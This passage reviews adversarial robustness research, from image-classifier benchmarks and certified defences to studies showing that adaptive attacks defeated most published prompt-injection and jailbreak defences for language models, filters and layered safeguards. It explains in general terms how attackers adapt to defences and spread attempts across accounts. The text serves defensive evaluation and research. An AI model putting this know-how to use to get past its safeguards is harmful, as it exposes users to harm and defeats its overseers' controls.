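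The method has improved a lot since 2017, according to results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines several white-box and black-box attacks. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model at the usual limit of 8/255 correctly classified 73.71 per cent of attacked images and 93.68 per cent of unaltered ones, compared with about 46 and 87 per cent for the 2017 network. But the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images after changes too small to matter to a person. It dates from 2024, and its training used an extra 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the leading model correctly classified only 42.66 per cent of attacked images.

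The second-placed model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is the first-placed model with an extra component. Its robust accuracy was 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the component reduced this to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the leader's score. On CIFAR-100, the component also seemed to add about two points until a better attack removed the gain. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks for this reason.

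*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training also scales poorly to larger models and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still fail if the attacker makes large changes to a few.

### A certified radius

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a stronger attack will fail. A certified defence calculates a radius for each image and proves that no change smaller than that radius can alter the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter did this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and returning the most common label. A small change to the image moves the noisy copies only slightly, so most of them keep their labels.

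If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies receive the winning label, the radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=84$ per cent, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1, so the radius is 0.5. The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, which makes each prediction slow and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

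Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs. The radius measures the total change, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so a total change of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by only a third of one colour step. Changing every value by 8 steps, which people can hardly see, gives a total of about 12, or 24 times the certified radius. The proof is valid, but an attacker can make much larger changes than it covers without being noticed.

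### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues argued that tests of defences for language models were worse in 2025 than tests for image classifiers had been a decade earlier. Most researchers used a fixed list of old attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose automated attack without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted an attack to each:

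| Kind of defence | Idea | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Add text that reminds the model of its task or its limits | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 95% or more; RPO, 98% |
| Training | Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | Check the text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
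| Secret knowledge | Run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case; MELON, 95% |

The attack on the MELON defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker knew fully how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure because no common one exists. They warn that the rates are therefore not necessarily comparable between defences, so the table should not be read as a ranking. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

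The study tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injection, mostly on agents that handle email, calendars or messages for a user. Its evidence about jailbreaks is therefore narrower than its overall result suggests, although the prompting and training methods it covers have similar weaknesses in both settings.

Tests of Circuit Breakers, the method mentioned earlier, show how much the choice of attack matters. Xu and colleagues tested it on two small open models with ready-made attacks, and it cut the success rate of one of the strongest by about 90 per cent. Nasr and colleagues' attack, which adapted to the defended model's answers, succeeded every time. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the first alone would have made the defence look much stronger.

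For seven of the defences, Nasr and colleagues also measured how well an agent still did its ordinary work. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model:

| Defence | Score on ordinary tasks | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
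| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted best, but with it in place the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell by almost half. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain robust if the filter were adjusted to raise fewer false alarms. The fixed attack never succeeded against MELON or PIGuard, which shows how misleading such an attack can be as a test of a defence.

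The underlying model mattered as much as the defence. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75 per cent of the time with no added defence and 47 per cent with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they did not test this.

### People against a search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared the participants with their search program on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Participants succeeded on all 29, while the program succeeded on 69 per cent with up to 800 queries for each.

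This comparison favours the people because many of them worked on each problem independently and only one had to succeed, whereas the program had a single run whose outcome depended heavily on chance. Of the three people who tried all 29 problems, the best succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program. The group clearly found attacks that the program missed, but the results don't show that a typical person is better at finding attacks than the program.

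All 29 problems involved prompt injection, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about jailbreaks. It is still a good reason for testers not to rely on a program alone.

### Defences with and without a bound on the attack

Adversarial training needs a set of allowed changes, a loss that measures harm and a search that reliably finds the worst case. Developers have all three for images, but for text the set of allowed changes is every possible prompt, no formula measures harm, and the available searches are unreliable. Rando and colleagues therefore see little hope of basing defences for language models on principles as firm as those for images.

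Developers can train models on attacks they already know. Three of the twelve defences used collections of such attacks for training, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on images, where training on a fixed set of adversarial examples also failed to stop new ones. Adding each new attack to the training data may stop that attack, as it did when spammers added words common in legitimate email, but the attacker can switch to another.

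Some developers instead alter the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) during training to teach it to behave safely despite the changes. Activations are continuous, so developers can use gradients and limit the size of the changes, as in classical adversarial training. But an attacker writes text, and rewording a request may change the activations much more than training did. A limit on activation changes therefore doesn't correspond to any clear limit on what a user can type.

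Certified defences depend even more on a bound on what the attacker can change. Suppose a developer could prove that a chatbot refuses a particular request whatever 20 tokens someone adds to the end. The proof would cover the short suffixes that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produces, but not an attacker who translates the request, splits it into parts or adds 21 tokens. Small changes are at least a large and important class of attacks on images, but most jailbreaks that people use would lie outside any such bound.

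Filters are quite easy to adapt from images to text, but they keep the same weaknesses. Attackers could fool an image classifier and its detector at the same time, and Nasr and colleagues did the same to language models and their filters.

One kind of defence against prompt injection has a stronger foundation. An agent can plan all its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside material, so hidden instructions can't add a new action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their tests because their attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. However, an agent that plans this way can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. The protection also relies on separating a trusted user from untrusted text, which isn't possible in a jailbreak because the user is the attacker.

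### Several safeguards around one chatbot

Companies increasingly protect their models with several safeguards at once. One example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly helped guard users against harmful content, but they are less sure how well these systems resist a determined attacker, because outsiders rarely know enough about them to design an adaptive test.

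The benefit of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If three safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1 per cent of attacks get past all three. If the same 10 per cent get past each one, two of the safeguards add nothing. An adaptive attacker looks for messages that get past all the safeguards at once. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

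Model Armor, a filter from Google, was the only proprietary product among the twelve defences. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the adaptive search's success rate from 100 to 90 per cent and raised the median number of queries it needed from 13 to 22, but the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell from 74 to 59 per cent. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. Their results support this for some filters but hardly for Model Armor, since the fixed attack succeeded almost as often with it as without it.

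Each safeguard also takes time and computing power. Xu and colleagues measured the delay added by several research defences. Checking a message with Llama Guard added about 0.8 seconds, while a method that rewrites the model's answers added almost 30 seconds. Circuit Breakers added only 0.2 seconds because its protection is built into the model's weights. A company that serves millions of users may reject a slow safeguard even if it works well.

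### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate for each attempt does not mean that a patient attacker will fail. Successes accumulate over repeated attempts just as a judge's mistakes do. If every attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 69 attempts give the attacker an even chance, and 300 attempts give

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1 per cent reduces the overall chance to about 26 per cent. The attacker can get back to 95 per cent by making about 3,000 attempts, which takes ten times as long.

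The extra length matters if each attempt uses up some of the attacker's resources. Suppose a company suspends an account after ten flagged messages. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a less than 10 per cent chance of succeeding with one account and would need 30 accounts to make 300 attempts. Someone who is merely curious would probably give up, but an organised group might not.

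Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If the 1 per cent average comes from one request in a hundred that always succeeds and 99 that never do, repeating a request 300 times doesn't help. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do much better than the formula predicts. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of attempts, whether the attacker could learn from them and how the successes were spread over the requests.

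### Whether the field is making progress

Rando and colleagues argue that the problems in adversarial machine learning for language models have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, so another decade of work may produce little recognisable progress. This is a weaker claim than the one in their paper's full title, which is that the field "is not making any progress".

The obvious objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Xu and colleagues ran thirteen ready-made attacks on ten models, and their results for six of them show both improvement and its limits:

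| Model | Average success over 13 attacks | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 68.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B did no better than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer models are not necessarily safer. The last three models resisted most of the attacks far better. Xu and colleagues attribute this to training models to reason about safety rules before answering, extensive testing by outsiders and layered safeguards, but they did not measure the effect of each separately. They also checked whether the newer models had seen the test requests during training, and concluded that this could not explain all of the improvement.

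Rando and colleagues reply that this is progress against average attacks, while the worst case has barely improved. The last column partly supports them. An attacker can choose the most effective of the thirteen attacks, which succeeded on at least 64 per cent of requests for every model in the table. None of the thirteen was designed for a particular model's safeguards, so an adaptive attack would probably do better. But the last column also shows some improvement, from 95 per cent to between 64 and 80 per cent, so "not any progress" is too strong. All six models are at least a year old, so the table is a poor guide to how well the latest systems resist attack.

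Another objection is that progress looks slow because researchers have finally turned to real problems. The limit of 8/255 was always a stand-in that few real attackers would respect. Jailbreak researchers could have set a similar limit, such as defending only against prefixes of a fixed length, but they mostly chose to study what attackers can actually do. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating attacks on real systems is valuable when the possible harm is clear, but for scientific understanding they recommend narrow, precisely defined problems.

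The history of image classifiers partly supports both views. On CIFAR-10, researchers used a shared test with a fixed limit on how much an attacker could change each image, so they could measure a rise in robust accuracy from about 46 to 74 per cent and notice when an apparent gain was false. Jailbreak research has no comparable series of results, because the requests, judges and attacks change from one paper to the next. Yet even a classifier with a perfect score on CIFAR-10 would be protected only against tiny changes to small pictures. If jailbreak research settled on a similarly narrow problem, it could also make years of measurable progress against attacks that nobody needs to use.

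A company may not need to solve the general problem if its layered safeguards make successful attacks rare enough. How rare is enough depends on the harm. A chatbot that writes an insulting poem once in 10,000 attempts has a minor fault, but the same rate could be unacceptable for help with a weapon capable of killing many people, since one success might be enough. Rando and colleagues expect such rare failures to matter more as models become more capable.

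They also object that layered systems tend to rely on secrecy, which may slow attackers but also keeps independent researchers from finding weaknesses first. A company could partly solve this problem without publishing its safeguards. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly which defences are in place, so that the tests cover an attacker who has already worked them out.
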